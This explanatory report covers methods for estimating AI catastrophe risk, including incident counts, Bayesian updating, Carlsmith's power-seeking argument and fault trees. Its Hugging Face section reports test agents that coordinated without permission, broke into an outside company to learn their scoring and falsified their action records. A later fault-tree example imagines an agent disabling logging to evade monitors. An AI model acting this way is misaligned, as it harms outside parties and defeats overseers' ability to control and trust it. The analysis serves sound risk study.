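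The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which scans the news automatically, held about 18,100 entries in early October 2026. The total is high partly because it includes "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. One hazard was a speech in which the head of the investment company SoftBank warned about superintelligent AI. The monitor also lists one deepfake video of the actress Janhvi Kapoor twice.

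Few of the entries resemble the start of a global catastrophe. Atherton's 148 entries include 27 on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence, 19 on errors in court filings and other formal records, and 18 on robots, vehicles and other physical systems. Another 11 concern AI agents, cybersecurity and misuse of operational systems. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

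Some entries involve deaths, including suicides after conversations with chatbots, a fatal crash in which the driver said driver assistance was on, and a US strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. A total death toll would depend heavily on judgments about cause, such as whether to attribute the deaths at the school to AI. A single entry can also cover many harms, because some entries summarise what happened to large numbers of users. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations.

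Severity is also hard to grade. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade entries from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded ten incidents with the same instructions. Their agreement scored 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents are a small sample, but extrapolating from small harms to large ones requires reliable measurements of their size, such as the death counts in the terrorism data.

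### Why the counts give no trend towards catastrophe

The number of reported incidents is a product of three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If reports of AI harm rise 50% in a year while use doubles and the share of harms reported stays the same, harm per use has fallen by a quarter. Reports would also rise 50%, with no change in use or danger, if journalists became 50% more likely to cover AI failures. The OECD notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

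Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check a media-based count against a better one, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays did not raise it much. California recorded at least one collision every month, but the database had no incidents in 54% of the months. Some of the database's incidents happened in other states, and the official record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would report. Even so, the database gave almost no indication of when collisions were becoming more frequent.

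For part of the period, Abraham and colleagues could also divide the number of incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though chance could explain the decline. Hardly any other use of AI has a public measure like miles driven.

Better data may not become public soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, mandatory reporting was narrow and fragmented. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, require a handful of developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. These reports would be the most useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but neither law requires their publication. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and that incident analysis "remains nascent"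 in AI safety.

Even a complete record would mix different systems and mechanisms. A rise in voice-cloning fraud since 2022 reflects cheaper tools and more criminals using them, and extending that trend to 2040 gives only a forecast of fraud. A forecast of loss of control would have to rely on the few, recent incidents in which agents acted against instructions. Agents can already do much more than they could two years ago.

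### Near misses

A single near miss can be informative if it includes some of the steps of a feared accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The core survived, so a count of meltdowns would have left the incident out. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

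The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such "accident precursors" systematically since 1979. Its analysts enter each event into a model of the plant, treat the failures that occurred as certain, leave everything else at its usual failure rate and calculate the probability of core damage. Suppose a cooling pump has failed, its backup fails one time in 100, and the operators would then fail to restore cooling one time in ten. The event then had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, which is the commission's threshold for a "significant" precursor. Adding up these probabilities over all events and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough rate of core damage, even for a period in which no core was damaged.

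The calculation depends on knowing which barriers were left and how often each one fails. No accepted model supplies this for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* sets out warning levels for loss of control, from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). Such a scale can rank incidents by how far they went, but it does not give the probability that an incident at one level would have continued to the next.

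A near miss can also lower later risk if someone can act on it. Nobody passed the lesson of Davis-Besse to the operators at Three Mile Island. After a fatal crash involving one of its test cars in 2018, Uber suspended all its self-driving operations and regulators opened investigations. Abraham and colleagues found that reported incidents with self-driving cars returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Anonymous users make deepfakes with freely copied software. Reports of deepfakes, adjusted for media attention and the availability of tools, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study.

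### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not a target in the test. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

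The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Some also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Where agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

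The investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13 and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark.

Several elements of the loss-of-control account were present. The agents pursued an aim their developer did not intend, coordinated without permission and harmed an outside party. But Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and much of the activity stopped when the agents' runs ended. Scientific American described the disclosed damage as limited.

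In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that she felt the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating known six months earlier, in which a single agent might alter a test or open an answer file. The figure describes how much of the scenario has appeared, not the probability that the rest will follow. Estimating that probability would require the kind of model that nuclear analysts have. Cotra thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that a takeover could plausibly grow from there.

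In July, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that nothing fundamentally surprising had happened, because OpenAI had built systems to hack, told them to hack and restrained them carelessly. He cited reports that the company's own staff were unsurprised. But he wrote before the investigation and described a single model trying to steal the answers. Haldar wrote *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* after the findings came out and still regarded the incident as more a problem of system design than of alignment.

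### How far one incident should move an estimate

These commentators can agree on every fact and still draw different conclusions, because their conclusions depend on their starting credence as well as on how likely the evidence was under each account. Suppose the chance of seeing such an incident by now was 50% if the loss-of-control account is right and 20% if it is wrong. The incident is then 2.5 times as likely if the account is right, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that it is right by 2.5. Someone who starts with a credence of 10% goes from odds of 1:9 to 2.5:9, or about 22%. Someone who starts with 0.1% goes from odds of 1:999 to 2.5:999, or about 0.25%. Both have updated correctly, but the first is still almost 90 times as confident as the second.

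Newport's view implies a likelihood ratio close to 1. If careless tests of hacking systems were going to cause a break-in whether or not AI tends to escape control, the break-in should not change anyone's estimate of that tendency. But the ratio also depends on how likely the details of the incident were under each account. Someone who expected a badly restrained system to break into something may not have expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves and falsify records. Cotra's surprise does not settle the matter either, since an event can be equally surprising under both accounts.

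Credence in the loss-of-control account also differs from the probability of catastrophe. Suppose that catastrophe has a 20% probability if the account is right and 1% if it is wrong. Raising credence in the account from 10% to 22% then raises the probability of catastrophe from 2.9% to about 5.1%. For the person who started at 0.1%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 1.02% to 1.05%.

The 700 attacking agents are much closer to one observation than to 700, because they ran in the same evaluation, on a few related models, and read one another's messages. A similar incident at another company, with different models, would be nearly independent evidence. With the same ratio of 2.5, it would raise the first person's probability from 22% to 41% and the second's from 0.25% to about 0.6%.

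### What quiet years show

If an event would raise a credence, its absence must lower it. With the same 50% and 20%, the person who went from 10% to 22% after the break-in should have dropped to about 6.5% if July had passed without one. Anyone who would have stayed at 10% then was using different figures, and the break-in should have moved them less.

Years without a catastrophe are most reassuring about dangers that should already be visible. Suppose one account of AI misuse implies a 10% chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people, while a rival account implies that such attacks will not happen. After ten years without an attack, a credence of 50% in the first account falls to 26%. The same reasoning applies to organisational accidents, where small disasters should greatly outnumber large ones. Quiet years count for more if AI use and capability are growing, because there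 are then more opportunities for harm each year. They count for less if nobody is looking for incidents, which is why Abraham and colleagues label the first phase in their scheme "no evidenced occurrence". The self-driving record shows how often a database can contain no incidents for a month in which collisions occurred.

Under two threat models, there could be years with few incidents to count even if the threat were real. Gradual disempowerment would leave no single event to record. In some versions of loss of control, a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed, so good behaviour would not distinguish it from a safe system. Cotra doubts that another warning as clear as the break-in will come before it is too late, because later agents could be better at hiding their actions and companies could play down what they find.

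Someone who expects misaligned systems to hide from the start has a reason not to be reassured by an absence of incidents, but cannot also treat a conspicuous failure as strong support for that view. If misaligned systems did hide from the start, agents would be less likely to leave 70,000 messages behind. The break-in is therefore some evidence against that version of the threat and for one in which failures appear early, while people can still correct them.

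## Multiplying the steps of one scenario

Estimating the probability of catastrophe from an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face requires a model of what would have to happen next. One method, decomposition, is to list the steps of a scenario, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It covers one version of the loss-of-control threat model, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and people fail to stop them.

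### Six premises and their product

The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, business strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning they can judge with reasonable accuracy what they would gain from power over people and their surroundings. Carlsmith argues that such a system would by default have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective.

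The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Claim | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
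| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives alignment difficulty only 40% because developers just need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, not in every conceivable one, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it and test it beforehand. He expects tests to expose many problems unless systems actively deceive their testers. If alignment does turn out to be difficult, he thinks a high-impact failure is more likely than not, because some of the many developers will be careless and the rest will feel pressure to keep up. His credence drops again at disempowerment, because a trillion dollars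 of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humans losing control of the world, and people would have strong reasons to respond.

Carlsmith warns readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high credences for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new credences for each premise.

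The 5.1% is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a developer might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The calculation excludes misuse and other threat models.

### Feasibility and incentives in 2026

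AI progress has largely settled the premises about feasibility and incentives. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous mathematical problems that human experts had failed to solve, and agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The coordinated break-in at Hugging Face suggests that agents also have at least some strategic awareness. AI companies have clear incentives to build agents, since they compete to sell them and use them in their own research. A strict reader could still object that no system reliably combines all three properties.

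If both premises are set to 100% and the other four credences stay the same, the product nearly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%. But there are reasons to change those four too. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for up to 50 years of research, and systems that arrive decades early leave less time for it. Someone who accepts that today's systems meet the definition must also estimate how much more capable later ones will be. That estimate used to be part of feasibility and now affects the credences for high-impact failures and disempowerment.

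### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own credences. Twelve did so for at least some of the premises, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who was sceptical that AI systems would seek power by default and that any disempowerment would be permanent. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He expects civilisation to waste any warning it gets, and points to the coronavirus pandemic, which in his view did trillions of dollars of damage without leading governments to ban risky virus research. Carlsmith answered that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had changed policy a great deal.

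Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters. The table compares their combined answers from May 2023 with those of Carlsmith and three reviewers, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Soares chose his six rough figures to test the method.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
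|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 85% | 77% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 90% | 75% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall answer | 5% | 1% | over 77% | 65% | 0.00002% |

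These five sets of answers are close on feasibility but very far apart on disempowerment, so progress since then has done little to bring the estimates together. With feasibility and incentives both set to 100%, the product is 81% for Soares, 9.9% for Carlsmith and 0.3% for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the world would reach the point where dangerous systems are feasible, wanted and hard to align, but they considered the rest of the path about 50 times less likely. Part of that gap comes from disagreement about how bad the outcome would be, since they gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, gave 50% because he thought uncorrected systems would probably have only subtly wrong values, and might even have better values than humans.

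When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave 1%, about five times the product of their answers for the separate premises. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because a group's combined answers need not multiply the way one person's do. The reviewers' figures differ in the opposite direction: the median of their twelve overall estimates is just under 3%, but multiplying their median answers for the separate premises gives roughly 10%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned the premises into an interactive model, reports the reviewers' median as 9.15%, close to the higher figure.

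The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that it escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, more than ten times the product of their answers on the six premises. But this estimate covers 130 more years and any route by which such a system could escape control.

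### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, which made his overall chance at most about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance overall, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 75%, and he won the nomination.

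Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, uses this forecast as its main example. It says a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The more likely mistake was assuming that a candidate who had already won four stages would still have only a 50% chance at the next. The entry attributes such errors to several habits.

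People are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so anyone who wants a low estimate for a claim can get one by splitting the claim into more steps. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 90% and someone splits it into 24 steps. Each step then needs an average probability of about 99.6%. A cautious person who gives each step 95% will conclude that the claim has a 29% chance of being true.

People also fail to revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and there is an even chance that the world is "fragile", where each step has a 90% probability, or "robust", where each has 10%. At the start, every step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But if the first step happens, the world is probably fragile, so the probability of the second rises to 82%. If the second happens too, the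 third rises to 89%, and each later step is at about 90% if all those before it have happened. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the correct answer of 27%, which is about 17 times the first estimate.

Finally, people treat optional steps as necessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, recommends giving up the method entirely: "It's a doomed methodology." The obvious reply is that the multiplication itself is always valid. For any events A₁ to Aₙ,

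P(all of them happen) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier ones)

Multiplying the probability of each step given the earlier ones follows the chain rule of probability, which holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. If the inputs are correct, the product is the probability that every listed step happens. That equals the probability of the outcome only if every step is necessary. Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the method usually gives low answers, because it is a single case that critics picked for its failure.

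Soares accepts the multiplication rule but doubts the probabilities people assign to the steps. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps lead to 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those two figures. Soares tested the effect on himself. He gave the three premises of a shorter version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick estimates for the six premises multiplied to 69%, although he had not changed his mind about anything. He considered both results too low.

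Carlsmith's own answers passed a similar test more easily. His three-premise version, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. But he tried to keep his figures consistent across versions, so this is not an independent check. In replies printed with Soares's comments, he argued that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark on the same day is tiny, and splitting it into parts correctly shows this. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for AI, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the systems will arrive, whether alignment will be difficult and whether humanity will fail to cope.

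But he conceded part of the criticism. He was considering a higher credence for disempowerment, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do much worse. Soares thinks few systems would be capable of the first but not the second.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them up to get a total that is far too high. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1% and an estimator gives each 3%, the total is 30% instead of 10%. People rarely write out such a sum. More often they say there are many ways for things to go wrong and leave the listener to imagine a large total.

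### Do the answers move together?

The reviewers' answers offer a rough test of whether people's views on the premises are independent. The six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 were positively correlated across reviewers, meaning that people who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give a high probability to the other. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, at least 13 of the 15 would be positive only about 0.4% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because the 15 correlations come from the same handful of people and are not independent. The calculation left out one anonymous reviewer and divided Soares's combined estimates evenly among the premises they covered.

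A shared belief could easily produce such a pattern. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly will tend to think alignment is difficult, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. The same person will also think disempowerment is likely, because people would have little time to react.

Correlation between reviewers matters for a reader who is unsure which reviewer to believe. If the scenario gets as far as a trillion dollars of damage, the pessimists have been right about several things in a row, and the reader should trust them more about what comes next. Thorstad's 0.5% for disempowerment should count for little if the step to which he gave 0.1% has already happened. The correlation does not show that any one reviewer multiplied badly. Soares, for example, may have taken full account of his earlier answers when he gave 95% for disempowerment.

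### Listing the steps to survival

In Carlsmith's report, catastrophe requires many things to happen, and humanity survives if any of them fails. Soares reverses this with an example in which humanity will be alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who wants to seem moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but they are no more extreme than Carlsmith's.

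Carlsmith had tried to keep wording from skewing the estimate by restating his argument in positive terms. In that version, humanity is safe if the systems do not become feasible, or if they do but there are no strong incentives to build them, and so on, which gives a 95% probability of safety. Soares replied that the structure is unchanged, because humanity still needs only one piece of good luck out of six. He thinks an estimator should list the requirements for catastrophe and the requirements for survival, make an estimate from each list, and then try to reconcile the two.

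The reconciliation depends on what happens when a list fails. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions, for instance if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Let s be the chance of survival when at least one condition is missing. If survival is certain when all three are met, then:

P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × s

If s is zero, the risk of catastrophe is 77.5%. If s is 50%, the risk falls to 39%, and if s is 94% it falls to about 5%, which is Carlsmith's original figure. Neither list gives a value for s, so the same person could accept both lists and all nine credences without contradiction. They would have to believe that humanity will usually survive even if Soares's conditions are not met. Someone who puts the risk at 77.5% and also accepts Carlsmith's six credences would have to believe that catastrophe has about a 76% chance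 if one of his premises is false.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report and gave the six premises a 30% chance, thinks that asking how to avoid catastrophe makes people imagine one system or a few. But survival requires that no developer anywhere deploy a system that takes over. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of avoiding this, the chance that all ten avoid it is only 35%. Carlsmith replied that a full account of how things could go well would also have to cover misuse and other dangers outside his report's scope.

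The way a list is structured affects the estimate even of someone who claims to know nothing. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) examines a model in which catastrophe occurs only if several layers of protection fail. He argues that indifference should lead to a higher probability of doom than one might first suggest, because of how the layers are related. Carlsmith's chain can illustrate how much the estimate depends on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. The chain can break at any of six steps or run all the way to catastrophe, so it has seven possible endings. It could seem neutral either to give each step an even chance, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 in 64, or to give each ending an equal chance, which makes it 1 in 7, or 14%.

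### Replacing numbers with distributions

A single credence for each premise hides how unsure people are about it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that when this uncertainty is included, the risk is much more likely to be low than the usual figures suggest. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates modified Carlsmith's premises for the survey by assuming that someone will invent artificial general intelligence, removing the 2070 deadline, and adding the condition that nobody deliberately orders the system to do something catastrophic.

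Multiplying the average answers to each question gave a risk of 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%. For the experts, the two figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. The direct estimate was higher in both groups, as it was for the superforecasters and Kokotajlo. Critics of multiplication would predict this difference, but a direct question can also cover catastrophes in which one of the listed premises is false.

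Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity has seen no signs of aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies the answers to get a single estimate. It repeats this 5,000 times. Bates treats the resulting distribution of estimates as a picture of the worlds humanity might be living in.

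The median of the 5,000 estimates was just under 3%, and about 5% of them were at 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by multiplying all 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean was about 9.6%, six times as high.

These averages differ because one low probability can make a product very small, and no other step can raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step that is certain leaves the product at 1.3%. Random draws therefore produce many very small products and a few large ones. The large ones raise the ordinary mean but hardly affect the median, while the very small ones lower the geometric mean.

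The dispute over the headline figure is about which average should guide decisions. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. If many planets were in this position, about 25% of them would suffer the catastrophe, which is the ordinary mean of the two figures. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3%, and an insurer who based premiums on it would go bankrupt. When a distribution describes which world one might be in, the ordinary mean is the probability to act on, so Bates's simulations support a figure nearer 10% than 1.6%.

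The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining different people's forecasts, and some comparisons on past forecasts favour it for that purpose. However, most of Bates's 5,000 estimates each combine answers from several people and may not match anyone's actual view. Bates puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the shape of the distribution, and says that any single average is misleading.

A more serious problem is that the method breaks up each respondent's answers. Suppose Soares and Thorstad were the only two respondents. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 69% for Soares and almost zero for Thorstad, with a mean of about 35%. If a computer instead picks each answer at random from either person, most combinations include at least one of Thorstad's tiny probabilities. The possibility that Soares is right about everything then gets much less weight, and the mean falls to 6.4%.

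This effect is milder in the survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the ordinary mean from 9.6% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. Much of the apparent fall in risk from the original 18.7% therefore comes from treating the answers as independent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers on each premise separately, which implies that about 5% of experts would put the risk above 27%, but three of the twelve reviewers did so.

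Mixing also treats disagreement between people as if it were uncertainty about the world. Forty-two people could all be wrong in the same direction, and a wide spread of opinions may include some that nobody should take seriously. The distribution is still useful for deciding what to investigate. In Bates's simulations, estimates of 50% or more make up a twentieth of the total but contribute at least a quarter of the ordinary mean. Answers on whether alignment is difficult and whether people could contain a power-seeking system were among those that best separated high-risk from low-risk estimates. The experts also put the chance that containment would fail at 76%, compared with 57% for the full group.

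## Risk models with many paths, and the paths they leave out

Carlsmith's chain follows a single route to catastrophe. Reactors and spacecraft can fail in many ways, and safety engineers use tree diagrams to combine them. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, while an event tree works forwards from an initial disturbance, branching wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail.

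### A small tree

Suppose a company's AI agents attempt a harmful action about ten times a year. An automatic monitor and a human reviewer both check what the agents do, and either can stop them. The fault tree for "nobody stops the action" could look like this:

| Failure | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses the action | Basic failure | 5% |
| No reviewer is on duty | Basic failure | 10% |
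| A reviewer on duty misjudges the action | Basic failure | 20% |
| Human review fails | Either reviewer failure | 28% |
| Nobody stops the action | Monitor and human review both fail | 1.4% |

Human review succeeds only if someone is on duty (90%) and judges correctly (80%), so it works 72% of the time and fails 28% of the time. The action gets through only if the monitor also fails (5%), so it has a 1.4% chance of getting through (5% of 28%).

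An event tree covers what happens next. Of the ten attempts a year, 1.4% get past both checks. If a network barrier then blocks 90% of those, harm reaches the outside world 0.014 times a year, or about once every 70 years.

That answer assumes the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that in one attempt in 100 the agent first disables a logging system that the monitor, the reviewer and the barrier all rely on. Harm then occurs about once in nine years, eight times as often as before, even though the table's figures are still correct for the other 99 attempts. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a serious worry with AI agents, some of which worked on falsifying the records of their own actions during the Hugging Face break-in.

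### Reactors and shuttles

According to Jackson and colleagues, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American plants and estimated that a reactor would have a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years of operation.

American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 years in total, with one meltdown, at Three Mile Island. If the estimate was right, there was a 22% chance of at least one meltdown in that time, so the American record is only weak evidence against it. Worldwide, reactors have run for about 20,000 years and five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is five times the predicted rate, although Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover.

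At the predicted rate, the probability of five or more independent meltdowns was only 0.4%. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they count as one accident, and the probability of three or more separate accidents was 8%. The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the estimate was too low. An error of about a factor of five would still be small compared with the disagreements about AI.

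The study was weaker on causes that could disable several safeguards together. In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables. The fire disabled several emergency cooling systems at once, and the operators had to improvise another way to get water to the core. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study greatly understated its margins of error. The group still supported wider use of the method.

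Estimates for the space shuttle were much further apart. After Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

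NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right. The managers could have made a better estimate by counting past rocket failures. The safety officer at the launch range had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought special care might reduce this to about 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

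Numerical models can also be too pessimistic. In the 1960s a contractor calculated that the Apollo programme had less than a 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home, but six of the seven attempts succeeded.

### Adapting the trees to AI

Reactor engineers could look up how often a valve sticks, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that no such table exists for the parts of a neural network. An AI system may also fail in a way that no one has diagrammed. The paper compares assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

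Assessors using this method work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They trace scenarios forwards with event trees and backwards from the harm with fault trees. To estimate a scenario's likelihood, they combine the probabilities of its steps, for example that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows.

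Assessors can base some of these probabilities partly on measurements. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that figure is partial evidence for one step. Steps that depend on how society responds mostly require judgment, so assessors choose a broad band of odds instead of an exact probability. The top band runs from 1:1 to 1:10, so a 10% risk and a 50% risk get the same label.

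The method's spreadsheet turns each scenario's likelihood and severity into a risk level, and the summary reports the highest level rather than a total probability of catastrophe. Suppose one system has a single disastrous scenario with a 1% probability, and another has 50 independent, equally severe scenarios, each with a 1% probability. The summary gives both systems the same rating, although the second has a 39% chance of at least one disaster. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so a reader could notice the difference there. Reporting the highest level is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it doesn't measure a system's overall risk.

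*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating AI risk the way insurers estimate losses from terrorism. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write detailed stories of catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters would judge how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. The process would then repeat with new stories.

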